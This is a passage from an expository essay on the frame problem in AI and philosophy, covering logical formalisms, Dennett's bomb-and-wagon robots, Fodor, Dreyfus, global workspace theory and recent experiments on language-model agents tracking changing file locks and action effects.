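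Reiter's precondition axioms do not solve this problem, since each contains an "if and only if" and so is correct only if its list of conditions is complete. McCarthy's default, that a boat can cross unless something prevents it, does not require a complete list. The program no longer has to prove that the rowlocks are sound, and someone can add a new obstacle without changing the rule. But the program will sometimes have to withdraw a conclusion.

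McCarthy applied the default by assuming that as few things as possible go wrong. Thielscher showed that minimizing failures in this way fails much as it did in the Yale shooting problem. Suppose someone puts a potato in the tail pipe and then tries to start the car, and each action succeeds unless something is wrong. In the intended minimal model, the potato goes in and the engine doesn't start. In another minimal model, the potato doesn't go in, perhaps because it is too heavy to lift, and the engine starts. Each model has one failure, so a program can't predict which will occur.

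Thielscher solves this by making "something prevents this action" a fluent. By default it is false at the start, and after that it changes only when something causes it to. Nothing at the start prevents anyone from inserting the potato, so the potato goes in, blocks the pipe and causes the engine to fail. His theory also allows for failures with no known cause, which he calls "miraculous". The program accepts one only after it has excluded every cause it knows of.

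### What a full solution has to handle

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a full solution to the frame problem must handle several complications, including indirect effects and simultaneous actions. Suppose the right latch is up, the left one is down and the case is closed. Flipping both at once leaves the left latch up, the right one down and the case closed. If somebody flips the left latch first, both are up for a moment and the case opens. Two simultaneous actions can therefore have a different effect from the same actions in sequence, but result(a, s), as McCarthy and Hayes defined it, takes only one action.

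Uncertain outcomes conflict with the inertia default. In an example that Thielscher credits to Sandewall, a driver parks in a neighbourhood where someone puts potatoes in tail pipes. After a wait, the pipe may or may not contain a potato. The inertia default alone would imply that the pipe is still clear, so the theory has to exempt this fluent from inertia while the car is parked.

Change that takes time needs similar exemptions. Gustafsson and Doherty describe a shot that begins at time 2 and ends at time 6. If the gun is loaded at time 2, Fred is dead at time 6, but the theory does not determine when between those times he dies. Water running into a bath is harder to model because its level keeps changing with no further action, so the theory needs a law that gives the level at each moment.

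McCarthy also wanted *elaboration tolerance*, the ability to add new facts to a theory without rewriting the old ones. Causal rules make this easy when the new fact is another effect of an action. For example, if a lamp inside the suitcase lights whenever the lid is open, one added rule covers every action that opens the lid.

A new exception is more troublesome. Suppose the suitcase can also be strapped shut, and the writer adds the rule strapped ⇒ ¬open. Together with the old rule, this implies that a strapped case cannot have both latches up. The program then concludes that nobody can lift the left latch if the right one is already up, when in fact the latch would go up and the lid would stay shut. The writer has to change the old rule, unless it was written as a default that applied only when nothing held the lid down.

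### How far the technical problem is solved

Murray Shanahan, who wrote the Stanford Encyclopedia's entry on the frame problem, judges the technical problem "more-or-less solved". He means that several solutions are adequate for research in logic-based AI, although people continue to improve and extend them.

This verdict is fair for domains in which someone can list the relevant fluents and actions in advance and say which fluents directly influence which others. Toy bricks, parcel deliveries and power plant pumps are examples. The axioms for these domains don't need to state what each action leaves unchanged, and a program can derive the indirect effects.

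Each method covers only some kinds of domain. McIlraith's translation excludes simultaneous actions and uncertain outcomes. Lin's 2003 compiler needs a finite list of named objects and is meant for actions with definite outcomes. Gustafsson and Doherty allow actions that take time or have uncertain outcomes, but in 1996 they had not yet dealt with actions that fail. Someone whose domain has all these features can't assume that the solutions will combine.

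The verdict is also more convincing for the frame problem than for the qualification problem. A default lets a program plan a drive without first checking the tail pipe. But if the program has no rule that a potato in the tail pipe can stop an engine, it will still predict that the car will start, even when its input includes the fact that someone has pushed one in.

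## The philosophers' problem of relevance

A programmer could add the missing rule about potatoes and tail pipes, but an adult knows thousands of such things, about ice, flat tyres and children playing behind the car. A program that had them all would need to find the one that matters in the current situation without going through the rest. Bar-Hillel raised this difficulty in 1958. Twenty years later philosophers took it up again and called it the frame problem.

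The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces the change to Daniel Dennett, who asked in 1978 how a creature with many beliefs can revise them when it acts so that they stay "roughly faithful to the world". In *The Modularity of Mind* (1983), Jerry Fodor asked which of its beliefs a robot ought to re-examine once it has begun a course of action. McCarthy and Hayes had asked the narrower question of what someone has to write down for the right conclusions to follow. Their problem arises even for the Missouri program, which never searches for anything. Dennett and Fodor wanted to know how a mind finds the consequences that matter in the time it has. In *Cognition in Context* (2008), Wheeler describes this wider frame problem as the difficulty of explaining how "non-magical systems" respond to what is relevant in a context.

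Suppose a robot takes a tea cup out of a cupboard. The cup has moved, but the teapot and the room temperature have not changed. If there was a spoon in the cup, the spoon has moved too. A robot with a small database could check every entry after every action, but one that knew as much as a person would have an enormous number to check each time it turned a motor.

### Three robots and a bomb

In *Cognitive Wheels*, Dennett (1984) tells a story about a robot, R1, whose spare battery is in a locked room with a time bomb. The battery is on a wagon, so R1 pulls the wagon out of the room. The bomb is also on the wagon. R1 has this fact in its memory but has not worked out that the bomb will come out with the battery, and the bomb explodes.

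The designers build a second robot, R1D1, which deduces the side effects of a plan before acting on it. It proves that pulling the wagon out will not change the colour of the walls. The bomb goes off as the robot is starting to prove that the wheels will turn more times than the wagon has wheels.

A third robot, R2D1, labels each implication as relevant or irrelevant so that it can ignore the irrelevant ones. It sits outside the room doing nothing. When the designers shout at it, it answers that it is ignoring thousands of implications and adding each new irrelevant one to a list of things to ignore, and the bomb goes off again.

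R1 missed a ramification. Dennett blames the STRIPS convention and quotes Garrett Hardin's remark that you never do just one thing. Under that convention, if Dennett carries his plate to the table, the turkey on it stays in the kitchen. A causal rule that things move with whatever they are resting on gives the right result for both the turkey and the bomb.

R1D1 fails because true premises have endless consequences and it has no guidance about which to derive. More axioms would only give it more to prove. R2D1 may have a good test of relevance, but it applies the test to every implication, which takes at least as long as deriving them. Dennett concluded that an intelligent agent must ignore most of what it knows and work with a well-chosen portion, which it cannot choose by considering everything.

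The story is a little unfair to logic, because a planner does not have to reason forwards from an action to all its consequences. Reiter's method of regression works backwards from the question. Let outside(x, s) mean that x is outside the room, and suppose that the bomb destroys the battery if both are on the same side of the door when it explodes. Two successor state axioms are enough:

- outside(x, result(a, s)) ↔ (outside(x, s) ∨ (a = pullout ∧ onwagon(x, s)))
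- intact(result(a, s)) ↔ (intact(s) ∧ ¬(a = explode ∧ (outside(Battery, s) ↔ outside(Bomb, s))))

The program must determine whether the battery will be intact if the robot pulls out the wagon and the bomb then explodes. Since both objects start inside the room, regression reduces this to whether, in the initial situation, the battery is intact and exactly one of the two objects is on the wagon. Both are on the wagon, so the plan fails. The program reaches this answer in a few steps, without deriving anything about walls or wheels.

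It can do so only because whoever wrote the second axiom had already decided what could affect the battery. Gryz (2013), in *The Frame Problem in Artificial Intelligence and Philosophy*, imagines that it is −100 °C outside the room, cold enough to freeze the bomb. Pulling the wagon out would then be safe, but the axiom does not include temperature, so the program would reject the plan. If the battery had been on the floor, the robot could have picked it up regardless of what was on the wagon. What is relevant depends on the context, and Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher critical of AI, warned of a regress, because recognising the context already requires picking out relevant features.

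### A midnight snack

Dennett called the wider frame problem a new and deep problem about knowledge that generations of philosophers had failed to notice. He thought they had missed it because they explained thoughts by what the thoughts mean. In his example, a child who gets a spanking whenever she takes a cookie soon stops taking them. A follower of Hume would explain that the idea of taking a cookie now leads to the idea of a spanking, and so to the idea of pain. This doesn't explain why the idea of pain makes her hold back rather than recite poetry or turn a pirouette. The answer seems too obvious to state, given what pain is, but anyone who has to build the child must design something inside her that has the right effects. Dennett compares the philosophers to people who claim to explain how a magician saws a lady in half by saying that he only appears to do it.

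His own example of the trick is getting himself a turkey sandwich and a beer at midnight. The plan is simple, but it depends on knowing that beer in the glass is no longer in the bottle, that mayonnaise does not dissolve knives, and that he cannot spread it with the hand that is holding the jar. People don't notice that they know these things, but a programmer finds out about them because a computer starts with no knowledge of the world.

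Dennett doubted that people store such facts as a long list of sentences, and thought speed was the harder requirement. He wrote that a walking encyclopedia will walk over a cliff, for all its knowledge of cliffs, unless it can find the right piece of knowledge in time. In private notes, *Reaction to Dennett's 1982 Cognitive Wheels*, McCarthy (1985) praised the comparison with the magician but complained that an encyclopedia would not even walk without a mechanism that reasons from its contents to an action, like the reasoning program he had proposed in 1958. He agreed with most of the rest of Dennett's paper.

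### Whether the philosophers changed the subject

Hayes was less friendly, writing in 1987 that "Fodor doesn't know the frame problem from a bunch of bananas". Sperber and Wilson (1996) quote the remark with some sympathy in *Fodor's Frame Problem and Relevance Theory*. Hayes did not deny that there was a broader problem, which he had called "the whole pudding" in correspondence with Dennett, but he objected to what Fodor was calling the frame problem.

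McCarthy also wanted to keep the name "frame problem" for the narrow problem. He suggested finding another name for the general one, and liked McDermott's phrase, "the prediction problem". He added, in February 1985, that he and McDermott agreed that nonmonotonic reasoning had essentially solved the narrow problem. McDermott and Hanks published the Yale shooting problem the following year.

Dennett apologised for taking the term but argued that if a solution to the narrow problem merely moves a deeper difficulty elsewhere, the deeper difficulty deserves the name. Reiter's solution fits this description fairly well, since it depends on a complete list of causes. But Dennett's argument is about which problem is more important, and Hayes was right about what the term had meant. Anyone who reads that the frame problem is solved, or that it is insoluble, needs to know which problem the writer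 means.

In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Shanahan separates three problems that the philosophers tended to treat as one. The first is the technical problem. The second is how a program can compute the consequences of an action without checking everything the action doesn't change. The third is how any set of sentences could capture relevance, when relevance depends on the context and nobody can say in advance what might matter.

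### Letting sleeping dogs lie

McDermott answered the question about computation with what he called the "sleeping dog" strategy. When something happens, a program updates the entries for the known changes and leaves the rest as they are, without checking them. Most symbolic AI programs do some version of this, including STRIPS and programs that use Thielscher's fluent calculus. The amount of computation an update needs then depends on how much has changed rather than on the total amount of information stored.

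For the robot with the tea cup, this means updating the location of the cup and the contents of the cupboard. The robot does not consider whether there is a spoon, because its goal has nothing to do with spoons. It will sometimes be wrong as a result. R1 followed the same strategy when it did not update the bomb's location.

Fodor objected that a program can safely leave its other beliefs unchanged only after it has found everything the action changed, and he asked how it could know that it had found everything. He called this "Hamlet's problem: when to stop thinking". The question has a definite answer in a domain where someone has written down all the influences between fluents. Thielscher's method for indirect effects, for instance, stops once the new state satisfies every constraint. But Fodor was thinking of a robot in the open world, where nobody has a list of all the influences.

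McDermott also pointed out that people miss consequences. A chess novice can lose a piece even though every fact needed to foresee the loss was on the board. Dennett had made the same observation about people who plan how to get a piano upstairs, and even walk through the operation beforehand, but then have to back out because of an obstacle they could easily have foreseen. He suspected that we avoid painting ourselves into corners less by planning well than by remembering stories about fools who did, and by checking our progress as we go. Shakey checked its progress in a similar way.

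This lowers the standard that an explanation has to meet. R1D1 was trying to be sure that it had overlooked nothing, and if no person can do that, a theory of human thought need not explain how it is done. Fodor replied that human fallibility does not explain where to draw the line between what a reasoner considers and what it ignores. The philosopher Sheldon Chow made a similar point in 2013 against those who hoped that rules of thumb would solve the problem. Fodor and Chow seem right, since people moving a piano may forget to measure the landing but do not spend the morning thinking about the colour of the walls. Dennett admitted that even the stories about fools are useful only to someone who remembers the right one at the right moment.

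### Fodor's argument against computation

Fodor thought that the wider frame problem might show something about the mind. He believed that perception works by computation, in mechanisms he called modules. Fodor (1985), in *Precis of The Modularity of Mind*, defines a module as a system that draws conclusions using only a limited store of information, whatever else the person knows. If an old friend jabs a finger towards your eye, you will blink, even though you are certain that he would never touch it. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two lines of equal length still look unequal after you learn that they are equal.

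Thinking is different. The move a chess player chooses may depend on what she believes about the position, about her opponent, and about what her opponent believes about her, and also on whether she wants to win. Fodor's term for this is that thinking is "unencapsulated", meaning that it can use information from any source. His argument, which he developed in several books from 1983 onwards, can be set out like this:

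1. Deciding what to believe may draw on anything one already believes.
2. It also depends on features of the whole system of beliefs, such as how simple the system is and how much of it a new belief would disturb.
3. Computation responds only to local features of what it works on, such as which symbols occur in a sentence and in what order.
4. So computation cannot explain how people decide what to believe.

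The first premise is true if it means that no belief is irrelevant to a question in principle. For example, news of a potato shortage is relevant to whether a car will start if the neighbours often put potatoes in tail pipes. But a mind that can draw on any belief does not have to go through all of them. Shanahan points out that a search engine can take a fraction of a second to find every page, out of several billion, that mentions both "banana" and "mandolin". It can do this because it indexed the pages beforehand. He adds that the comparison is limited, since an index does not explain how anyone would decide that bananas and mandolins were worth looking up.

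Sperber and Wilson deny that people use all the relevant evidence they have. Their example is choosing a dinner for Granny. You decide on osso bucco because you remember that she likes Italian food, that she raves about a restaurant known for that dish, and that she has complained about always getting kedgeree at your house. After so many years you have far more evidence about her tastes. Perhaps she once said that you can't find good veal any more, but your choice was reasonable even though you didn't recall this. Sperber and Wilson argue that if rationality required all the relevant evidence, there would be no reason to stop at your own memory, since there is more in libraries and in Grandpa's head. People don't consider everything that is relevant, so there may be no such ability to explain.

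Fodor supported the second premise by comparing thinking with science. Scientists prefer a theory that is simple and that disturbs as little as possible of what they already accept, and they cannot judge either quality by looking at a single sentence. Steven Pinker replied in *So How Does the Mind Work* that the achievements of science belong to a whole community over millennia. One person's common sense is much more modest, so the gap between common sense and existing computer models may be an illusion. Peter Carruthers, in *On Fodor's Problem*, sketched a design in which specialised modules share their results through sentences of natural language, and people judge explanations with principles they already use to interpret speech and decide whom to believe. He thought a brain or a computer could run such a system in a reasonable time.

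These replies weaken the comparison but don't remove the premise. Ordinary decisions also depend on how beliefs fit together. Hearing that there are no trains tomorrow ruins Ann's plans if she meant to go by train, but makes no difference if she meant to drive. The sentence alone therefore doesn't determine how much it affects her plans.

The argument fails, at least as a proof, at Fodor's third premise, which is false if it means that no computation can depend on a whole system of beliefs. A program can take both Ann's plan and the news about the trains as input and compare them. The method of keeping as many old facts as possible also depends on the whole collection of facts, and a program can carry it out for a few toy bricks.

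It is more plausible as a claim about the amount of computation required, because people have far too many beliefs for a program to try every combination. Pinker objected that Fodor was considering the wrong sort of computer. He argued that the mind may be a computational system without having the structure of a Turing machine, the imaginary device that reads and writes one symbol at a time, so the practical limits of Turing machines are irrelevant. This correction is fair but does not by itself supply a method. In the 1980s some people hoped that machines doing many operations at once would solve the problem, but Dennett and McCarthy both doubted that hardware could replace the ideas that were needed.

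Fodor's remaining point is that nobody had explained how a computer could take account of so many beliefs quickly enough. This was reasonable in 1983, but it only described the state of research, and he needed a stronger argument to show that computation could never do it.

### Effect against effort

Sperber and Wilson also had a positive theory. They define a piece of information as more *relevant* the more it affects what a person believes and the less mental effort it takes to process.

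Suppose you have bought a lottery ticket, and the prizes are $10, $500 and $1,000. The message that you have won $500 is more relevant than the message that you have won one of the three prizes, because it has all the effects of the vaguer message and more, for no extra effort. It is also more relevant than a convoluted sentence about square roots from which you could work out that you have won $500. The two are logically equivalent, so they have the same effects, but the convoluted sentence takes more effort to understand.

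A mind cannot compare every possible combination of facts to find the most relevant, since the effort would outweigh any benefit. Sperber and Wilson propose that it starts with whatever is easiest to notice or recall. This can work because the facts that come to mind easily tend to be the ones that matter. Evolution and learning have made people notice sudden noises more than constant ones, and faces more than feet. Memory is organised so that seeing a snake makes beliefs about snakes easier to recall than unrelated beliefs.

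Their answer to Hamlet is that people always have several trains of thought competing for attention. The mind puts more effort into one while it is producing results and gradually drops it when the results stop. It only needs to detect whether effect and effort are rising or falling, without calculating either. They accept that such a mind would pursue some useless thoughts for too long and abandon some promising ones too early. It would rarely make a scientific discovery, which they think is realistic for one person working alone.

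In *Context selection and the frame problem*, Chiappe and Kukla argued that relevance theory does not solve the frame problem as Fodor defines it. Sperber and Wilson agreed, and said that they had never claimed otherwise. Chiappe and Kukla also complained that the theory does not specify which facts memory stores together, so its defenders can choose the groupings to suit whatever they want to explain. Sperber and Wilson replied that psychologists can test such groupings, for example by measuring whether recalling one fact makes another quicker to recall.

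The theory describes a way of drawing the line, which Fodor said an appeal to human error failed to do. It explains less about why the line falls in the right place. That depends mostly on how memory is organised, and Sperber and Wilson acknowledge that they have no theory of memory of their own. Dennett's designers could accept the whole theory and still not know how to arrange R1's memory so that thinking about the wagon brings up the bomb.

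### Fridgeons

Fodor also objected to the inertia default. The usual reason for assuming that a fact persists is that most things stay the same when someone acts. There are obvious exceptions, such as exploding a bomb in the room, but Fodor's deeper point was that whether most things stay the same depends on what counts as a thing that can change.

To show this, Fodor invented the *fridgeon*. A particle is a fridgeon at a given time if and only if Fodor's fridge is on at that time. When he switches his fridge off, every particle in the universe stops being a fridgeon. If being a fridgeon is a property like any other, flicking one switch changes a property of nearly everything.

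Nelson Goodman had used a similar invented predicate in 1954 to raise a problem about learning from experience. For some future time t, an object is *grue* if it is green and the time is before t, or if it is blue and the time is after t. Every emerald examined so far has been green, and therefore also grue. The evidence seems to support "all emeralds are grue" just as well as "all emeralds are green", but they imply different colours for emeralds after t. Generalising from experience works only with suitable predicates, and Fodor's example suggests the same about inertia.

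The logic has no trouble with fridgeons, as Shanahan observes in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. One sentence covers every particle:

fridgeon(x, s) ↔ (particle(x) ∧ on(Fridge, s))

A program needs a successor state axiom for whether the fridge is on. It can use that axiom to work out which particles are fridgeons whenever someone asks, without storing or updating the answers. Fikes and Nilsson treated "on" and "above" similarly, making "on" primitive and deriving "above" from it.

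But the logic does not determine which predicate should be the primitive one. If P is some particular particle, the definition implies

on(Fridge, s) ↔ fridgeon(P, s)

so one could equally well start with fridgeons and define what it is for the fridge to be on. Everyone can see that this would be perverse. The open question, as Shanahan puts it, is what principle rules it out.

Gryz thinks the question is again about relevance. He argues that there is no need to invent strange properties, because an elementary particle's location is a natural property and changes even more often than whether the particle is a fridgeon. People leave a particle's location out of their reasoning because it makes no difference to anything they do. Sperber and Wilson offer a more specific criterion, which is whether anything further follows from a fact. Nothing further follows from a particle being a fridgeon,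 but food in a fridge that is on will keep longer and taste different. Useful concepts usually belong to a theory of what causes what. Sperber and Wilson admit that strange concepts, such as those of astrology, can also have many consequences, but they expect minds to favour roughly true theories because those give some control over the world.

This is a good reason to leave fridgeons out of a planning program, and it fits the causal rules that fixed the suitcase example. It does not justify a general law that most things stay the same, and perhaps no such law is true. Logicians do not need one. In the example with 20 actions and 50 fluents, the claim that most facts persist covers only those 50, which someone chose because they were worth tracking. McCarthy's suggestion that inertia can be a convention about what speakers mention also avoids the need for such a law, since people can follow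 the convention without counting the properties of the universe.

### Whether it is just the problem of induction

Inertia and induction can look like one problem because both depend on a choice of predicates. In 1991 the philosopher James Fetzer argued that the frame problem is an instance of the problem of induction, which is to justify some conclusions about the future over others. Hayes disputed this the same year, and the claim has remained controversial.

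Dennett had already given what seems to be the best argument against it. He imagines that R1D1 has completely solved the problem of induction and knows the exact probability of every effect of its actions. It believes with probability 0.7864 that the wagon's wheels will make a noise, with probability 0.999996 that there will be no live elephants in the room, and with probability 0.997 that the bomb will stay on the wagon when it moves. R1D1 needs the last of these beliefs, but even perfect knowledge of the probabilities would not give it a way to find that belief among all the others before the bomb goes off.

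The argument also applies to the technical problem. Someone who is certain that painting a block doesn't move it, and that looking up a telephone number doesn't make anyone leave the house, doesn't need a theory of induction to settle either question. But they would still have to write the frame axioms or find a way to do without them.

Fetzer's comparison fits the justification of the inertia default better. Whether Bill is still at home after Ann has looked up his number depends on how long she takes and how often he goes out, which can be learned only from experience. None of the formalisms described earlier contains such evidence. Unless someone adds the information that people go out, a default rule supports the conclusion that Bill is still at home equally after a minute and after a thousand years.

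## Systems that do not reason with stored sentences

A robot that looks for a cup whenever it needs one does not have to infer that the cup is still where it was. It stores no sentence about the cup that an action could make false, so nobody has to write frame axioms. The original frame problem concerns descriptions of actions in logic, so it does not arise for a system that has no such descriptions. The wider frame problem is harder to avoid, because the robot still has to respond to the right features of its surroundings and, if it plans ahead, foresee the consequences that matter.

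### A regress of contexts

Hubert Dreyfus held that the wider problem comes from treating knowledge as a store of separate facts. *Why Heideggerian AI Failed* (Dreyfus 2007) illustrates this with Minsky's frames for typical situations. A frame for birthday parties lists the facts that normally matter at one, but a program can use it only after recognising that it is at a birthday party. If recognising this takes another frame, the program has the same difficulty recognising when that frame applies.

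Wheeler quotes an older example in which Dreyfus imagines a program that interprets a picture. The program can identify two dots as eyes only if it has already recognised a face. To recognise the face, it must separate shape and hair from shadows and highlights, which it can do only if it expects faces, as in a domestic scene. It must then recognise the scene as social rather than meteorological, so that it attends to the people and not the clouds.

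Wheeler traces the regress to the assumption that a system starts from data with no significance of their own, such as the brightness of each point in an image. A rule then has to supply the significance, but the rule is another stored item, so a further rule must determine when to apply it. Rules of thumb don't obviously help. If the system has to choose the right one, it already needs a sense of what is relevant, and if it applies the same ones everywhere, it will often ignore the wrong things.

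The regress arises only if a system must select each rule before using it. A program can instead run many detectors continuously and let their results support one another, so that a likely face makes the dots more likely to be eyes, and vice versa. Ordinary cameras now find faces without first identifying the kind of scene. The picture is therefore no longer a good example of the regress, but it is less clear how far the same method extends to contexts that nobody prepared the system for.

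### Robots that consult the world

Dreyfus drew his alternative from the philosophers Martin Heidegger and Maurice Merleau-Ponty, who thought that people mostly deal with things through skill, without consulting a mental description of them. A teacher in a classroom ignores the chalk dust but attends to the chalk marks on the blackboard. If the room gets too warm, she notices the windows. She never infers that writing on the board leaves the windows as they were. According to Dreyfus, experience has trained her to respond to changes that have mattered before and to ignore the rest.

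In the 1980s Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, built robots on a similar principle. The robots kept checking their sensors instead of consulting a stored description because, as he put it, "the best model of the world is the world itself". Brooks thought one of his simulated robots could handle the frame problem because it had no internal description to go out of date. This approach became known as *situated robotics*.

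Wheeler's main example is a robot that Barbara Webb modelled on the female cricket, which finds a mate by following the male's song. The eardrum nearer the sound vibrates more strongly, so the cricket can reach the male by repeatedly moving towards that side. Two nerve cells, one for each ear, link the eardrums to her movements. Their activity fades at a rate that matches the rhythm of the male's song, and a sound with a different rhythm has no effect on where she goes. The cricket therefore never has to sort relevant sounds from irrelevant ones. Wheeler concludes that such a mechanism has its context built in and does not need to work out which context it is in.

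Wheeler accepts that this solves only part of the problem. Mechanisms like the cricket's can explain flexible action within one context, but people also move between contexts, and there is no fixed list of these. To explain this, he proposes systems in which each part continually affects many others and is affected by them, so that the whole system can reorganise itself. This does not yet explain why such a system would reorganise itself in the right way. Dreyfus complained that when Wheeler returned to the frame problem at the end of his 2005 book, he asked readers to trust his informed intuitions.

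Dreyfus also thought that Brooks's robots "finesse rather than solve" the frame problem. They respond to a few fixed features of their surroundings and do not learn, so they never face a change in what is relevant. He made the same objection to Pengi, a program by Phil Agre and David Chapman that played a computer game in which the player and some penguins kick blocks of ice at each other. Pengi followed a rule for when to kick, and its programmers had decided in advance what could be relevant. The objection also applies to the cricket, although evolution, rather than a programmer, determined what is relevant to it.

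A robot that has to plan faces a further difficulty. It can look at the wagon and the bomb, but not at the situation that would result from pulling the wagon out. The world cannot serve as its own model for situations that do not exist yet and may never exist.

Wheeler and Dreyfus disagree about whether a solution can include any internal representations. Wheeler allows some and describes a robot by Nicolas Franceschini and colleagues that steers towards a light. As it moves, it builds a temporary map of nearby obstacles relative to its own position and uses the map to choose its next movement. Dreyfus replied that all representations are part of the problem, since the system must find the relevant ones. This seems too strong for Franceschini's robot, which has only one use for its map.

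### The smell of a carrot

Dreyfus preferred a model of the brain by the neuroscientist Walter Freeman, based on experiments with rabbits. When a hungry rabbit finds food by sniffing, the connections between its nerve cells strengthen according to how well the food satisfies it. When it meets a similar smell again, activity across its whole olfactory bulb settles into a characteristic pattern, called an *attractor*, as a ball rolls to the bottom of a bowl. On Freeman's account, the attractor reflects what carrots have meant to the rabbit in the past and prepares it to eat, without a further step of identifying a carrot and inferring what to do.

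Freeman also found that when a rabbit learned a new smell, its patterns for all the other smells shifted slightly. If memory works like this, there is no list of separate items to search or update. Dreyfus thought this showed how past experience could make relevant things stand out directly.

Dreyfus admitted that some cases looked much harder, such as betting on a horse. A bettor usually considers the horse's age, past performance and jockey. But it may also matter that the horse is allergic to goldenrod, or that the jockey has just quarrelled with the owner, and an experienced bettor can recognise that such a fact is relevant on hearing it. Dreyfus wrote that even this ability no longer seemed a mystery, given Freeman's work on how rabbits recognise smells they have learned. The bettor's ability is a large step from that. Shanahan objects in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy that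 Dreyfus never explains how people work out what is relevant in such cases.

Dreyfus concluded that a machine would need more than a model of the brain to learn to act intelligently in our world. It would also need a detailed model of people's bodies, needs, pleasures and culture, because what matters to people depends on these. He thought that computers containing such models "haven't a chance of being realized in the real world".

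### A competition to be heard

Shanahan and Baars (2005), in *Applying global workspace theory to the frame problem*, accepted that the mind processes information but denied that a single process has to find everything relevant. They argued that Dennett's story misleadingly suggests otherwise, because his robot goes through a long list of implications one at a time.

They relied on *global workspace theory*, which Bernard Baars had developed as a theory of consciousness. On this theory, the brain contains many specialist processes that run at the same time, most of them unconsciously. They compete for access to a shared workspace, and the winner broadcasts its information to all the others, which respond to it and compete again. This repeated cycle produces a single train of thought from many parallel processes.

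Suppose someone looks at an inkblot that resembles an elephant. A central process might check whether it is a face, then a butterfly, and so on through everything the person has ever seen. In Shanahan and Baars's model, a specialist process that constantly checks for elephant shapes becomes active and wins access to the workspace. The other specialists can then relate the elephant to their own domains.

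Shanahan and Baars also pointed out that the number of steps needed to find an item in an index grows only with the logarithm of the number of items. About 30 comparisons are enough to find one entry among a billion. Shanahan later illustrated the point with search engines. He and Baars accepted that it is harder to find a relevant fact that a person has never stated but that follows from several of the person's beliefs.

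The main objection is that the theory does not fully explain how the right process gains access. One method that Shanahan and Baars suggest is for each process to rate its own relevance, with the highest rating gaining access. But a good rating depends on the task. The elephant shape matters to someone describing the inkblot but not to someone washing it out of a shirt. Broadcasting can help by telling every specialist what the task is, but each specialist must still use that information to rate itself correctly, and the theory does not explain how.

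Brain-imaging studies give the theory some support. Words that people see consciously activate much more of the brain than words they see without awareness. This is evidence that the brain broadcasts information, but it doesn't establish that the theory's mechanism makes that information relevant. Shanahan and Baars tentatively suggest that consciousness may go together with a solution to the frame problem.

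Computer models of analogy test the proposal more directly, since a useful analogy can come from any subject. The model ARCS compares a new problem with every stored case. In the worst case, its computing time on an ordinary serial machine grows with the square of the number of cases, so a thousand times as many cases could take a million times as long. Shanahan and Baars admit that ARCS gives their argument "only modest support". Another model, MAC/FAC, first runs a crude comparison that takes little computation on all the cases at once and then compares only the best few carefully, which is at least a way to take everything into account without examining everything closely.

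### Neural networks and attention

A neural network stores what it has learned in the strengths of its connections, not in sentences. Shanahan and Baars report an argument by Pim Haselager and Hans van Rappard that such networks still face the wider problem. The argument starts from the *systematicity* of thought, which means that anyone who can think that Ann phoned Bill can also think that Bill phoned Ann. If a network is used to explain this ability, it faces the frame problem just as a system of sentences does. This is presumably because a mind that can combine its ideas freely can form endless thoughts about any situation and must somehow find the useful ones. The Stanford Encyclopedia also cites Richard Samuels for the view that the problem can arise for networks.

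The argument seems right about what needs explaining, but it doesn't show that networks cannot do it. Language models are a good test because they are networks that work on sentences. Most use a mechanism called *attention*. As the model processes each word, it compares that word with the earlier ones and gives each earlier word a weight that determines how much it affects the result. Training sets the connections that produce these weights.

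Dennett argued that an agent cannot choose what to ignore by considering everything. A language model's attention mechanism does something close to this with its input text, which is possible because the comparisons are simple and run in parallel. The amount of computation rises steeply with the length of the text. Nothing guarantees that the attention weights are right, and whether they usually are would have to be tested by experiment.

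Such experiments can test quite different abilities. A model may correctly carry over the facts that an action leaves unchanged but miss the action's indirect effects. Or it may handle both unchanged facts and indirect effects well when given the relevant facts, but fail to identify those facts itself.

### Keeping track of locks

In *Computation, Not Memory* (October 2026), Mouseli and Moayedi tested whether agents could keep track of changing facts. An agent had to move every unlocked log file into an archive without touching any locked file. The first message listed which files were locked. After that, a background job occasionally switched one file from locked to unlocked or the reverse. It announced which file it had switched, but not whether that file was now locked.

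In the situation calculus, one successor state axiom covers all this:

locked(f, result(a, s)) ↔ (a = lock(f) ∨ (a = toggle(f) ∧ ¬locked(f, s)) ∨ (locked(f, s) ∧ a ≠ unlock(f) ∧ a ≠ toggle(f)))

A simple program that replays the history with such a rule always tracks the locks correctly. The agents also had the full history, but they did not have such a rule.

Mouseli and Moayedi measured how often two small open-weight models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-9B, broke the rule about locks when trying to move or delete a file. When the models answered directly, Qwen3-8B broke the rule in 22.8% of attempts and Qwen3.5-9B in 15.2%. When they wrote out their reasoning before each command, the rate fell to 1.4–2.3% for Qwen3-8B and 3.4–4.8% for Qwen3.5-9B, depending on how much of their earlier text stayed in the prompt.

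Keeping earlier reasoning in the prompt made little difference to these rates in eight-turn episodes but helped more in sixteen-turn episodes. Qwen3-8B's rate was 4.6% when it reasoned afresh each time with its earlier replies removed, and 1.7% when it could also see all its earlier reasoning.

Old notes could also mislead the models. For each model, Mouseli and Moayedi chose 75 cases in which the model had correctly noted that a file was unlocked and the background job then locked it. When Qwen3-8B answered directly, it tried to move the locked file in 31 cases with its notes in view and in 10 without them. Qwen3.5-9B did so in 17 cases with its notes. Both models responded more to the change when they reasoned afresh, but Qwen3-8B still tried to move the file in 21 cases. In all 21, the same file had also been switched earlier. When the researchers reran the test, numbering the announcements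 reduced these errors from 26 to 13.

These mistakes are almost the opposite of the ones that missing frame axioms cause, because Qwen3-8B too often treated the file as unlocked after something *had* happened to it. Having the right facts available was not enough, since an accurate table of all the locks did not reproduce the benefit of the model's own reasoning. Both models are small, so their error rates are weak evidence about the best agents of 2026, but the experiment is unusually good at separating whether a model stores a fact from whether it uses it.

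### Crates, blocks and indirect effects

In *ProRAC* (November 2025), Wu and Liu used a method much like progression to try to improve language models' reasoning about actions. The model first extracts the initial state, the actions and the question from a text. It then updates the complete state after each action, with a separate request for each, and answers the question from the final state. The prompt describes what every action requires and does.

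They tested GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-V3 on three sets of questions. The easiest, TRAC, covers toy blocks and at most five actions. When asked directly, GPT-4o correctly judged what would be true after the actions in 94.7% of cases. With ProRAC, all three models scored 100%. ActionReasoningBench is harder, with up to 19 actions. The table gives the percentage of correct answers to its questions about the final state in the Depots domain, where trucks and hoists move crates, and the Visitall domain, which involves moving between connected places.

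| Model | Depots, asked directly | Depots, ProRAC | Visitall, asked directly | Visitall, ProRAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
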